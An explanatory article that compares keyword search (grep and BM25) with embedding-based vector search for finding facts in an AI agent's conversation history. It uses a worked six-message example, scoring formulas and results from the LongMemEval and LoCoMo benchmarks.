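# Keyword search versus vector search for finding facts in an agent's conversation history

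## Why does an agent have to search its own conversation history?

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a response. A language-model agent combines a model with a second program, the harness, which gives the model tools (such as a search command, a file editor or a calendar), runs the tools it requests and returns the results. People use some of these agents as assistants for months, and someone who mentioned an invoice in March may well expect the agent to give the invoice number in June. But the model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount. To answer a question in June about something from March, it needs the relevant text from March back in that window.

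The simplest way to give an agent its conversation history is to put the whole record back into its context window each time, and this is enough when the record is short. Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic made a million-token window generally available for two of its models (*1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*). AI Toolbox (2026), a software vendor, gives the same size for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and estimates that it holds roughly 555,000 words, or a year of chat.

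Whether a year of conversation fits in a million-token window depends on how much someone talks. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests chat assistants on histories of up to 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per session. A session is one continuous conversation with a date. At that rate, a million tokens hold about 330 sessions, which is eleven months for someone who has one session a day and under four months for someone who has three. The window also has to hold the instructions, files and tool results for the agent's current task.

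Rereading the history also costs money with every question. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic launches 1M-token context window on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026) lists a price of $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6. At that price, a history of 115,000 tokens would add about 58 cents to each question, and one of 900,000 tokens would add $4.50.

Models also tend to answer worse when the few words that matter sit among a hundred thousand irrelevant ones. Wu and colleagues gave models either the whole history or only the sessions that held the answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 87.0% of the questions right with the selected sessions and 60.6% with the whole history. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from the same year, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The loss is probably smaller for the models of 2026, but the relevant text is still a small share of the history. *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval*,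 a copy of the test on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a question about how many days of social media breaks the user took in total. The full history takes 111,471 tokens, while a prompt with only the parts needed for the answer takes 244.

### Store, retrieve, answer

A system that searches its history instead of rereading it works in three stages, which Wu and colleagues call indexing, retrieval and reading. It first stores the history as separate items, each a whole session or a single turn. Some studies define a turn as one message, and others as a user message with its reply, a pair that Wu and colleagues call a round. When a question arrives, the system searches the store using either the user's question or words the model picks, and gets back the *k* items that match best. The model then reads these items and writes an answer.

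Some systems store only the facts that a model extracts from a conversation and discard the original text. This saves space but loses detail. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT 97 questions about conversation histories of only three to six sessions. At that time, ChatGPT kept a list of facts about its user. Running on GPT-4o, it answered 57.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o with the full text of the sessions answered 91.8% correctly. ChatGPT had generally recorded the needed fact at first, then altered it while compressing its notes.

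If an agent stores the original words of its conversations, it needs a way to find them. Keyword search returns the items that contain the query's words or character strings. Vector search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It returns the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Hybrid search runs both and combines their results.

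### A history of six messages

Suppose that a user sends an agent these messages between March and June:

- **T1** (3 March): "I paid the Hendricks invoice, number 4417, this morning."
- **T2** (5 March): "I sent the Henriksen invoice, number 4471."
- **T3** (9 April): "My car started making a grinding noise, so I took it to the garage."
- **T4** (2 May): "The mechanic says the brakes need replacing."
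- **T5** (20 May): "Another invoice came today from the plumber, and I still have to pay it before the end of the month."
- **T6** (11 June): "I changed the brake pads on my bicycle at the weekend."

Later in June the user asks three questions.

**Q1: "What was the number of the Hendricks invoice?"** T1 contains the answer, 4417, so it is called the evidence for this question. The other five turns are called distractors. T2 is a difficult distractor because its name and number are nearly the same as T1's.

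Answering **Q2, "What was wrong with my vehicle?"**, requires both T3 and T4. In T3, the car goes to the garage with a grinding noise. T4 contains the mechanic's diagnosis, worn brakes, but doesn't mention a car. T6 also mentions brakes, but on a bicycle.

**Q3: "Which invoice have I not settled yet?"** The answer, in T5, is the plumber's invoice. T1 is about an invoice the user has paid, and T2 is about one the user sent to somebody else.

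### Measuring the search and the answer

The usual measure of a search is Recall@k, the share of a question's evidence that appears among the first *k* results:

Recall@k = (evidence items in the first *k* results) ÷ (all evidence items for the question)

If a search for Q2 returned T3, T6 and T4 in that order, Recall@1 and Recall@2 would both be one half, and Recall@3 would be 1. Researchers average each of these scores over all the questions in a test. Hit@1 is the share of questions whose top result is evidence. The search for Q2 would count as a hit because T3 came first, even though T3 alone is not enough to tell what was wrong with the car.

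Recall figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies count the same things. Using vector search on their longest histories, Wu and colleagues measured a Recall@5 of 0.706 when the items were sessions and 0.582 when they were rounds. Five sessions contain far more text than five rounds, and the model still has to find the right sentence in them. *HeadMem* (2026) selects 2,048 tokens rather than a fixed number of items, so it counts an evidence turn as found if the selection includes at least half of the turn's tokens. The studies also use different numbers of questions. The code that Wu and colleagues released skips the 30 questions that have no answer in the history, which leaves 470, while *HeadMem* averages over 479 questions with marked evidence.

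None of this shows whether the user got a correct answer. Most studies measure that as answer accuracy, and because a correct answer can take many forms, they use another model to grade the responses. This judge is given the question, a reference answer and the system's response, and marks the response right or wrong. Wu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against human experts and found agreement above 97% overall, with a low of 90% on some of the questions with open-ended answers.

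### LongMemEval

Most of the evidence on searching conversations comes from two test sets. In LongMemEval, a user talks with an AI assistant, and each of the 500 questions has its own history. Human writers composed the questions from model-generated drafts, most of which they discarded, and broke each answer into the statements needed to reach it. Two models then acted out a conversation around each statement, and the simulated user was told to mention the fact only in passing. For example, a user who has bought a car asks for help with car insurance. Editors revised about 70% of these conversations.

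The evidence sessions were then mixed with filler sessions. Half of the filler was simulated chats about other parts of a user's life, and half came from two public collections of chats. The filler must not contradict the evidence. Real histories are likely to be harder to search, because real people return to the same subjects and change their plans, which produces more near-misses like T2.

LongMemEval-S, the version that most studies use, has about 115,000 tokens per question. *MoM* (2026) counted an average of 47.7 sessions per history, of which 1.9 hold evidence. In September 2025 Wu and colleagues removed sessions that interfered with the correct answers, and *HeadMem* measures the cleaned histories at about 105,000 tokens. The counts below follow *ContextFact* (2026), and the examples are from Wu and colleagues.

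| Question type | Questions | Example and answer | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session, user | 70 | "How long is my commute to work?" (45 minutes each way) | A fact the user mentioned once |
| Single-session, assistant | 56 | The romantic restaurant in Rome that the assistant recommended (Roscioli) | Something the assistant said |
| Single-session, preference | 30 | Accessories to suit the user's photography setup (Sony-compatible ones) | A past remark that should shape new advice |
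| Multi-session | 133 | "How many musical instruments do I currently own?" (4) | Several remarks to collect and count or compare |
| Knowledge update | 78 | "Where did I go on my most recent family trip?" (Paris; an earlier session has Hawaii) | The latest state of something that changed |
| Temporal reasoning | 133 | Months since the last museum visit with a friend (5) | When something happened, or in what order |

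Thirty of the 500 are abstention questions, which rest on a false premise. One asks how many fish are in the user's 30-gallon tank, but the user has mentioned only a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon tank. The right response is that the history doesn't contain the answer.

LongMemEval-S fits inside the context window of most current models, so penfieldlabs (2026) argue in *We audited LoCoMo* that it tests the use of a context window more than it tests memory. This is a good reason not to take a high score as proof of a good memory system, but it matters less when comparing two search methods that give the same model small selections from the same histories. The longer version, LongMemEval-M, uses the same questions with 500-session histories, which exceed a million-token window. *MemStrata* (2026) gives its model 24,000 retrieved tokens, about 1.6% of such a history, and answers 427 of the 500 questions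 correctly (85.4%). *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) is a different test, built from records of web agents at work.

### LoCoMo

LoCoMo contains conversations between two simulated people, with no assistant involved. In *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave model-driven characters personas and timelines of life events and had pairs of them converse over many sessions. Human annotators then corrected the results. The public release keeps the ten longest of the original fifty conversations. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) reports that these average 27 sessions, 588 turns (single messages here) and about 17,400 tokens, roughly a seventh of a LongMemEval-S history. *H-Mem+* (2026) counts 1,986 questions of five types, or nearly 200 per conversation.

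| Question type | Questions | Example and answer | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | "What did the charity race raise awareness for?" (mental health) | One stated fact |
| Multi-hop | 282 | "What LGBTQ+ events has Caroline participated in?" (Pride parade, school speech, support group) | Events mentioned at different times |
| Temporal | 321 | "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?" (7 May 2023) | The date or order of events |
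| Open-domain | 96 | "Would Melanie be considered a member of the LGBTQ community?" (likely no) | An inference from what someone said |
| Adversarial | 446 | Made-up example: when did Melanie go to the support group? (only Caroline went) | Something the conversation does not contain |

The temporal example shows why a store has to keep dates. *SF-AMS* (2026) reproduces the message behind it, in which Caroline says she went to the group "yesterday". The data on Hugging Face date that session 8 May 2023, so working out the answer, 7 May, requires both the message and the session date. The same data identify question types by numbers alone, which may explain why studies sometimes disagree about a question's type. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) labels the question about Caroline's events single-hop, although its answer combines three events. The question counts as multi-hop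 under the definitions in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026). The open-domain question also appears in *SF-AMS*, and the charity-race question comes from *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026).

Many studies drop the adversarial questions and report on the other 1,540. *H-Mem+* counts correct refusals on the adversarial questions separately, but that count is misleading by itself because a system that finds almost nothing will refuse many questions. In its comparison, an older system, H-Mem, refused correctly on 396 of the 446, more than any other system, but had by far the lowest score on the questions that have answers.

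LoCoMo's conversations are short enough for any current model to read whole, so a test on them cannot establish that search is necessary. Giving a model the whole conversation does show which questions are hard for reasons other than search. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 the complete conversations, and it scored 80.3 on single-hop questions, 58.9 on temporal questions and 53.9 on multi-hop questions.

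Maharana and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference. Li and colleagues object that this penalises correct answers for their wording. Later work, such as *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025), also uses a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge answers. When penfieldlabs wrote a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions, the judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of wrong names and dates but accepted most of the vague answers. A weak search tends to produce vague answers because it finds the right conversation but misses the detail. The audit also found errors in 99 of the reference answers, or 6.4%. A lead of a point or two on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence that one search method is better than another.

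## How does keyword search work, and what does it miss?

Keyword search matches words rather than meaning, so a search for "vehicle" misses a message that only says "car." Agents mostly use grep, which returns every line that contains a given string, and BM25, which ranks stored turns by the query words they contain.

### Grep

Grep is a Unix command from the 1970s that reads a file from top to bottom and prints every line containing a given string. If the six example messages are in a file, one per line, a search for "Hendricks" prints only T1, which is all an agent needs to answer Q1. A search for "invoice" prints T1, T2 and T5.

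The string can also be a regular expression, a pattern in which some symbols stand for a choice of characters. The pattern `Hen[a-z]*` matches both Hendricks and Henriksen, and `car|van|truck` matches any line with one of those three words. Because grep compares characters rather than whole words, "brake" also finds the "brakes" in T4, and "car" would find "card" and "scared". By default grep treats capital and small letters as different, so "hendricks" finds nothing.

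Grep prints matches in file order, regardless of relevance. When there are two hundred matches, an agent usually reads only the first few. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained a language model to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with grep-style commands, and the model routinely kept only the first five to ten lines of results. In one failure the paper describes, a common keyword matched weaker passages that came earlier in the file than the good one. Conversation files normally run from oldest to newest, so this kind of cutoff keeps the oldest matches. For LongMemEval's question about the user's most recent family trip, it would favour the session about Hawaii over the later one about Paris, which is the right answer.

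Some of the tools that studies call grep do rank their results. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a grep tool that orders turns by their number of matches. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of times each keyword occurs by its length in characters, since longer words are usually more specific, and adds the results. With the keywords "Hendricks" (nine letters), "invoice" (seven) and "number" (six), T1 scores 22, T2 scores 13 and T5 scores 7. That order is right, but the rule would give "yesterday" as much weight as "Hendricks", and a message that repeated "invoice" four times would score 28 and beat T1.

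### The inverted index and BM25

BM25, which information-retrieval researchers developed in the 1990s, handles both of those cases better. It usually runs on an inverted index, which works like the index of a book: for each word, it lists the turns that contain it and how often. Because a program builds the index in advance, a search reads only the entries for the query's words.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, built an index of this kind for REFIND, a system that lets an agent search unmodified chat logs. Their program converts the text to lower case and splits it at spaces and punctuation. It drops stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", and reduces the rest to stems with the Porter stemmer, a set of rules for removing English endings. The query goes through the same steps. Building the index takes no call to a model, and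 a new turn only adds entries, so the agent can search it at once. For the six messages, the index would include these entries:

- **brake**: T4, T6
- **hendrick**: T1
- **invoic**: T1, T2, T5
- **number**: T1, T2

BM25 gives each turn a score by adding up a contribution from every word in the query:

score = sum over query words of [ weight × *f* × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (*f* + k₁ × (1 − b + b × *L* ÷ average *L*)) ]

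weight = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the turn, *L* is the turn's length in words, *N* is the number of turns in the store, and *n* is the number of turns that contain the word. The symbols k₁ and b are settings, for which Li, Zhang and colleagues use the common values 1.2 and 0.75.

The weight makes rare words count for more. In a store of 500 turns, a word that occurs in one turn has a weight of 5.81, and a word that occurs in half of them has 0.69. An older version leaves out the "1 +", so it gives zero to a word found in exactly half the turns and a negative weight to anything more common, which is awkward in a small store.

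The rest of the first formula limits the effect of repetition, because a message that uses the word "invoice" twice as often is probably not twice as relevant. This limit is called saturation. In a turn of average length, with k₁ = 1.2, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two by 1.38, three by 1.57 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier never reaches 2.2.

The setting b controls how much a long turn's score is lowered to correct for its length. Long turns contain more words, so they match more queries by chance. At b = 0 length has no effect, and at b = 1 the correction is applied in full.

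Q1 is "What was the number of the Hendricks invoice?" Removing the stopwords leaves three words to search for. "Hendricks" occurs in one of the six turns, "number" in two and "invoice" in three. With the length correction off (b = 0), a word that occurs once in a turn adds its weight to that turn's score, so each score is a simple sum of weights.

| Turn | "Hendricks" | "number" | "invoice" | Score |
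|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.540 | 1.030 | 0.693 | 3.263 |
| T2 | 0 | 1.030 | 0.693 | 1.723 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| T3, T4, T6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

T1 comes first by a wide margin, and nearly half of its score comes from the name. Saturation protects that lead, because "invoice" can add at most 1.525 to a message's score however often it is repeated, which is less than a single "Hendricks" adds. The order stays the same with the length correction on (b = 0.75, counting every word), which gives 3.56 for T1, 2.04 for T2 and 0.53 for T5, by far the longest of the six messages.

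Databases that offer text search differ in how they split and weigh words, which can affect the answers. In *Cognis*, a paper from the software company Lyzr, Daftari, Patel and colleagues (2026) replaced the text index of the database MongoDB with the BM25 index of the search engine OpenSearch, keeping the same embedding model and reranker. The judge's score rose from 71.3 to 85.9 on LoCoMo's open-domain questions, but it rose by less than two points on single-hop questions and did not rise on multi-hop questions. Word overlap with the open-domain reference answers rose by only one point, so part of the large jump may be due to the judge.

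### When the words differ

Q2 is "What was wrong with my vehicle?" Neither of its content words, "wrong" and "vehicle", occurs in any of the six messages, so every turn scores zero, including T3 and T4, which contain the answer. Researchers call this vocabulary mismatch. Changing k₁ or b doesn't help, because the formula only adds up scores for words that match.

If the index keeps stopwords, the search for Q2 returns a misleading result, which is worse than an empty one because the agent can tell from an empty result that the search failed. The question shares "my" with T3 and T6, and the bicycle ranks above the car because T6 is shorter. In a store of six turns, "my" even has the same weight as "number".

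Keyword search can also miss a fact when the query names a category and the user named only its members. One question in LongMemEval is how many musical instruments the user owns, but a user who has mentioned a guitar, a drum kit and a piano may never have typed "musical instrument". Storing the user's message together with the assistant's reply helps somewhat, because the reply often names the subject again. If the assistant had answered T4 by asking how old the car was, a search for "car" would find the pair.

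Q3, "Which invoice have I not settled yet?", fails less visibly. "Settled" matches nothing, which leaves "invoice", and T1, T2 and T5 each contain it once. Without the length correction, they tie at 0.693. With it, T2 scores 0.82, T1 scores 0.76 and T5, the only correct one, scores lowest, at 0.53. The question depends on "not", but most stopword lists include that word. Keeping it would help little, since T5 has the phrase "still have to pay" instead.

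Stemming handles only regular changes of form. It joins "brake" with "brakes" and "pay" with "paying", but the Porter rules don't connect "paid" with "pay", so a search for "paid" finds T1 and misses T5. The rules also sometimes join largely unrelated words, such as "university" and "universe", which have the same stem. Joining "brake" with "brakes" can also return unwanted results. A search for "brakes" on a stemmed index returns both T4, about the car, and T6, about the bicycle.

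### Common words, pronouns and misspelt names

A word that appears in many messages does little to narrow a search. Most LoCoMo questions name one of the two speakers, and if a store keeps the speaker's name with each message, that name appears in about half the messages. In a 588-message conversation stored this way, BM25 gives "Caroline" a weight of 0.69 and a word that occurs in three messages a weight of 5.13, so it ranks mainly by the other words in the question. Grep doesn't weight words, and a search for "Caroline" alone would print about 300 lines. The same problem arises with the name of a partner or colleague whom an assistant's user mentions every day.

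Pronouns give keyword search almost nothing to match. Suppose the user had written after T4, "They fixed it on Friday for 240." That message answers a question about what the brakes cost, but it contains neither "brakes" nor "cost". To catch such messages, REFIND also returns the two turns before and after each match, within the same session. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed four of REFIND's features one at a time, removing the neighbouring turns lowered accuracy the most on their 50 questions from LongMemEval-S. However, this only helps when there is a match nearby, and Q2 has no match anywhere in the record.

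Keyword search can also miss dates expressed as "yesterday" or "last week". Caroline's message about the support group says "yesterday", so a search for "7 May" doesn't match its text. REFIND lets the agent set a start and end date, and discards turns outside that range before scoring the rest. In the experiments by Sen and colleagues, a preprocessing step extracted dated events from the conversations, and the grep tool searched these records as well as the original messages. Some of grep's success with dates in those experiments is therefore due to the extraction step.

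Exact matching also misses misspelt names. If the user asks in June about the "Hendriks" invoice, a grep for that spelling finds nothing. BM25 can still match "number" and "invoice", which T1 and T2 both contain. T2 is shorter, so BM25 ranks it first when length correction is on, and the agent may well report 4471, the number of the wrong invoice. *GrepSeek* found the same weakness with accented letters, where a name typed without its accents didn't match the spelling in the text.

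Fuzzy matching accepts words that differ from the query by a limited number of edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Hendriks" is one edit from "Hendricks", so a limit of one finds it. "Hendrix", which speech-to-text software could easily produce, is three edits from "Hendricks". Raising the limit brings in false matches, especially for invoice numbers, since 4417 matches 4471 at a limit of two.

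### How often do the words match?

Despite these failures, keyword search suits many questions about a conversation because they concern something that somebody said in specific words. A name, an invoice number or a book title has few synonyms, and a person who asks about it later will usually repeat it. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute keyword search's strength on chat logs to names, products, places, dates and quoted phrases. *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval* (2026) calls BM25 a strong baseline, especially where questions and answers share their wording. Sen and colleagues similarly suggest that LongMemEval rewards finding literal dates, counts and phrases, but they also note that grep returns nothing if the model never tries a string that occurs in the message.

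It is less clear how many questions are of this kind. Daftari and colleagues say that about 30% of conversational-memory queries contain a specific name, date or technical term, and that most of the others are looser requests such as "What do I like to do?" They describe this as an observation and give no count to support it. One of their examples, "What did Sarah say?", would suit keyword search only if the history seldom mentioned Sarah.

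Test sets may also have questions that share more words with the evidence than they would in real use. Models wrote LongMemEval's evidence conversations to fit the answers, so some of the questions' vocabulary probably passed into the evidence. *FormBench* (2026), a patent search test whose questions come from the passages that answer them, shows how much shared wording can matter to BM25. When a model reworded the questions, the weighted share of their words that also occurred in the right passage fell from 0.687 to 0.264, and BM25's score fell by 77%. Six neural search models also lost 43–52%, so the rewording probably made the questions harder in general, and nobody had checked that they kept their meaning. Even with the original wording, BM25 scored 0.51 on the quarter of questions that shared the most words with their passages and 0.19 on the quarter that shared the fewest.

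In conversations between real people, the messages needed to answer a question often share no words with it, at least for one kind of question. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026), in *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, studied REALTALK, a set of ten conversations that pairs of people carried on by message over 21 days. They compared the 108 questions that require combining several messages with the evidence for each. Of the 294 evidence messages that had text, 63.3% shared no content word with the question. Another 33 consisted only of media, such as pictures, and had no text to search. For example, the evidence that someone behaves irresponsibly may be one message about health precautions and another about work, and neither has to contain the word "irresponsibly". The 63.3% figure somewhat overstates the problem for a stemmed index, because the comparison counted "brake" and "brakes" as different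 words. It also excludes REALTALK's 620 other questions, which ask for single facts or about time and probably share words with their evidence more often.

The overlap may be lower still when no one has asked a question. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion over up to 120 days. The person's latest message served as the query, and the search had to find the earlier messages needed for a good reply. When those lay outside the current exchange, BM25 put at least one of them in its first five results 24.8% of the time, against 0.5% for a random choice. The figure was 42.4% when averaged by person instead of by message. Two people account for 73% of all the messages, and in histories as long as theirs an incidental word matches more irrelevant messages. BM25 might have done better on the original text,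 because a model reworded every message before release to protect the participants. The rewording kept names consistent but could easily have replaced a repeated phrase with two different ones.

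## How does vector search work, and what does it miss?

Vector search can match "vehicle" with "car" because it compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, that an embedding model assigns to a text. The length of the list is the model's number of dimensions. The list is also a vector, an arrow to a point in a space with that many dimensions. A search returns the stored turns whose arrows point in nearly the same direction as the question's.

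### Training on matching pairs

The numbers in a vector are learned in training, so nobody chooses what each one stands for. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model, which computes a vector for every token. To get one vector per text, they either average the token vectors or keep the vector of one special token. They then collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and train the model to place the two vectors of each pair closer to each other than to the vectors of other texts.

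The quantity that training tries to lower is the loss. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) writes out the usual one:

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺ ÷ τ) ÷ (exp(s⁺ ÷ τ) + sum over wrong passages of exp(s⁻ ÷ τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between a question and its right passage, each s⁻ is the question's similarity to a wrong passage, and τ is a setting that controls how much small differences count. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right passage scores 0.8, and two wrong passages score 0.6 and 0.3. The fraction in brackets is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Nearly all the loss comes from the passage at 0.6. If that passage moved up to 0.75, the loss would rise to 0.48. So training mostly corrects near-misses, if the training data contain them.

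*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes several sources of wrong passages for training. The method that takes the least computation processes many question-passage pairs together and, for each question, treats the other questions' passages as wrong answers. Most of these are about other subjects, so the model learns only to separate broad topics. Developers get harder examples by using BM25 to find passages that share many words with the question but don't answer it, or by taking the wrong passages that the embedding model currently ranks highest. Shah and colleagues argue that a model learns only the distinctions that training requires. If the training data seldom included two invoices to people with similar names, training did little to place T1 and T2 far apart.

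### Storing and comparing the vectors

When a new turn arrives, the program embeds it once and stores the vector beside the text. When a question arrives, only the question needs embedding. The program then compares its vector *q* with the vector *t* of each stored turn, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *t*) = (q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + q_d t_d) ÷ (|*q*| × |*t*|)

In this formula, *d* is the number of dimensions, and |*q*| is the length of the vector *q*, √(q₁² + q₂² + … + q_d²). The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

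If *q* = (1, 2, 2) and *t* = (2, 1, 2), the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. For *t* = (2, −2, 1), the products add up to 0, so the similarity is 0. Most embedding models scale every vector to length 1, which makes the division unnecessary.

Comparing the question with every stored vector always finds the closest ones, but it takes too long when the store holds many millions. Approximate nearest-neighbour search is faster but doesn't guarantee finding the closest vectors. It groups neighbouring vectors into clusters, or links them into a network, and then examines only the parts of the store likely to hold close matches. It finds most of the true nearest neighbours but can miss a conversation turn whose vector lies just inside a cluster it skipped. Examining more clusters lowers that risk but takes longer.

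One person's history seldom needs approximate search. Someone who exchanges 100 messages a day with an agent produces 36,500 a year. If each message is stored as a vector with 1,024 dimensions, comparing a query with all of them takes about 37 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Approximate search matters more to a service that keeps many users' messages in one index. If the service finds the nearest vectors first and then discards other people's messages, few of the right person's messages may remain.

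### The three example questions

The similarity scores in this table are invented. They show how a typical embedding model might rank the six messages for the three questions.

| Turn | Q1: number of the Hendricks invoice | Q2: what was wrong with my vehicle | Q3: invoice not settled yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (paid Hendricks, 4417) | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| T2 (sent Henriksen, 4471) | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
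| T3 (car, grinding noise) | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| T4 (mechanic, brakes) | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| T5 (plumber's invoice, unpaid) | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| T6 (bicycle brake pads) | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

For Q2, vector search ranks T3 and T4 first, although neither shares a content word with the question and BM25 gave both a score of zero. T6 is close behind because a bicycle is a kind of vehicle and worn brake pads are a common fault. If T6's score were 0.04 higher, it would push T4 out of the top two results and cut Recall@2 from 1 to 0.5.

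A minimum score doesn't reliably remove false matches like T6. A threshold of 0.5 would drop T6 here, but for Q3 it would keep both T1, which the user has already paid, and T2, which somebody else owes. Without a threshold, vector search always returns *k* results, however poor they are. None of the six messages mentions a dentist, but if the user asked about one, the agent would still get the three closest messages. A grep for "dentist" would return nothing.

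### Names, numbers and negation

For Q1, keyword search gave T1 nearly twice T2's score. In the invented vector scores, T1 leads by only 0.03 because the two messages mean almost the same thing. One vector has to represent the whole message, and a couple of different letters or two swapped digits barely change its overall meaning. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* calls this the single-vector bottleneck, where a high score can reflect general similarity without reflecting the one detail the answer depends on.

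Shah and colleagues likewise list exact matching and negation among what is often lost when a model compresses a text into one vector. The loss of negation affects Q3. "Not settled" and "paid" are opposites but share a topic, so T1 scores almost as high as T5.

Few studies directly measure this problem in conversations, and the nearest evidence concerns search in general. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that widely used embedding models have blind spots for particular entities (people, places and other named things), and that a small added model can predict them. How often an agent confuses Hendricks with Henriksen probably depends on the embedding model and on how many similar messages the history contains.

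### Similar messages crowd out the right one

As a history grows, it collects more messages that resemble any given one. Someone who owns a car for three years may write about the garage a dozen times, and all of those messages lie close to Q2. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) tested whether age or competition from similar items harms an embedding-based memory more. When stored items faded with time but had no competitors, recall hardly declined. The exponent for the speed of forgetting was about 0.009, fifty times smaller than in people. Recall declined more steeply as similar items accumulated.

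One possible reason is that, in the same experiments, only 17 or 18 independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the vectors, whatever the model's official number of dimensions. The vectors therefore have much less room to spread out than a figure like 1,024 suggests. *With Argus Eyes* cites related work in which false matches increased as the index grew, and increased faster for compact embeddings than for sparse representations, the family that includes BM25.

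### One vector for a long session

A system can embed each turn or each whole session. Embedding whole sessions produces a smaller index, but a session about holiday plans that mentions an allergy once gets a vector that mostly represents holiday plans. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this context dilution in *Back to Basics* and measured it on LoCoMo. With one vector per session, Recall@3 was about 0.44 for short sessions and fell below 0.30 as sessions grew longer.

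Some of that fall may have a simpler cause, the input limit of the main embedding model, Contriever. It builds on BERT, which takes at most 512 tokens at a time, and LoCoMo's sessions average about 640. If the program embedded each session in one piece, the embeddings left out the end of any session over the limit.

Their system, Nano-Memory, still returns whole sessions but finds them through single turns, where a turn is a message with its reply. It embeds every turn separately and scores a session by its best turn:

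score of a session = the highest similarity between the question and any one of its turns

Suppose two sessions have ten turns each. In the first, one turn scores 0.7 and nine score 0.1. In the second, every turn scores 0.25. Averaging gives the first session 0.16 and the second 0.25, so the vaguely related session ranks first. Using only the best turn gives them 0.7 and 0.25, which reverses the order. When Wu, Chen and colleagues averaged the best two, three, five or ten turns instead of using only the best one, the results got steadily worse.

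On LoCoMo, with Contriever as the embedding model in both cases, the method raised recall considerably:

| Method | Recall@3 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per session | 49.95 | 58.31 | 71.80 |
| MemGAS, the best of the other systems | 56.85 | 67.98 | 81.22 |
| Nano-Memory, best turn | 69.39 | 76.33 | 86.46 |

The first and last rows both count sessions, so their figures are comparable. Answers improved less. GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted 40.33% of the answers with one vector per session and 43.42% with best-turn scoring. When a language model also removed everything irrelevant to the question from the retrieved sessions, the figure rose to 48.84% and the text given to the answering model fell from 2,685 tokens to 1,403.

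On LongMemEval-S, best-turn scoring had lower recall than MemGAS, which searches the history in units of several sizes at once, although MemGAS gave worse answers. Embedding turns separately can also miss facts because a short message may mean little by itself. "They fixed it on Friday for 240" contains nothing that would help either an embedding model or BM25 connect it to brakes. Shah and colleagues describe a remedy called contextual retrieval, in which a program adds a short explanation to each piece of text before embedding it, for example that this message is about the car's brakes. They warn that if the added context dominates, the pieces become too similar.

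### Is there a limit to what one vector can find?

Better training might reduce all of these failures, but *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that it cannot remove every failure. For any fixed number of dimensions, some combinations of texts can't be the top results for any question, whatever the model.

The proof assumes a store of *n* texts in which, for every possible set of *k* texts, some question vector scores those *k* above all the others, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest outside it. Any two different sets each contain a text that the other lacks. Call the one from the first set A and the one from the second set B. The first set's question vector must score A above B by at least 2γ, and the second set's must score B above A by at least 2γ. That is possible only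 if the two question vectors lie at least 2γ apart.

So a ball of radius γ around each question vector touches none of the other balls. All question vectors have length 1, which means that every ball fits inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, volume grows with the radius to the power *d*, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ) ÷ γ)^d small ones. Therefore:

number of possible sets of *k* texts among *n* ≤ (1 + 1 ÷ γ)^d

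The six example messages form 15 pairs. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, the right side is 11^d, so at least two dimensions are needed for every pair to be able to be the top two results. A store of 10,000 texts needs at least 8 dimensions for all pairs, 33 for all sets of ten and 1,354 for all sets of a thousand, which is more than many embedding models have.

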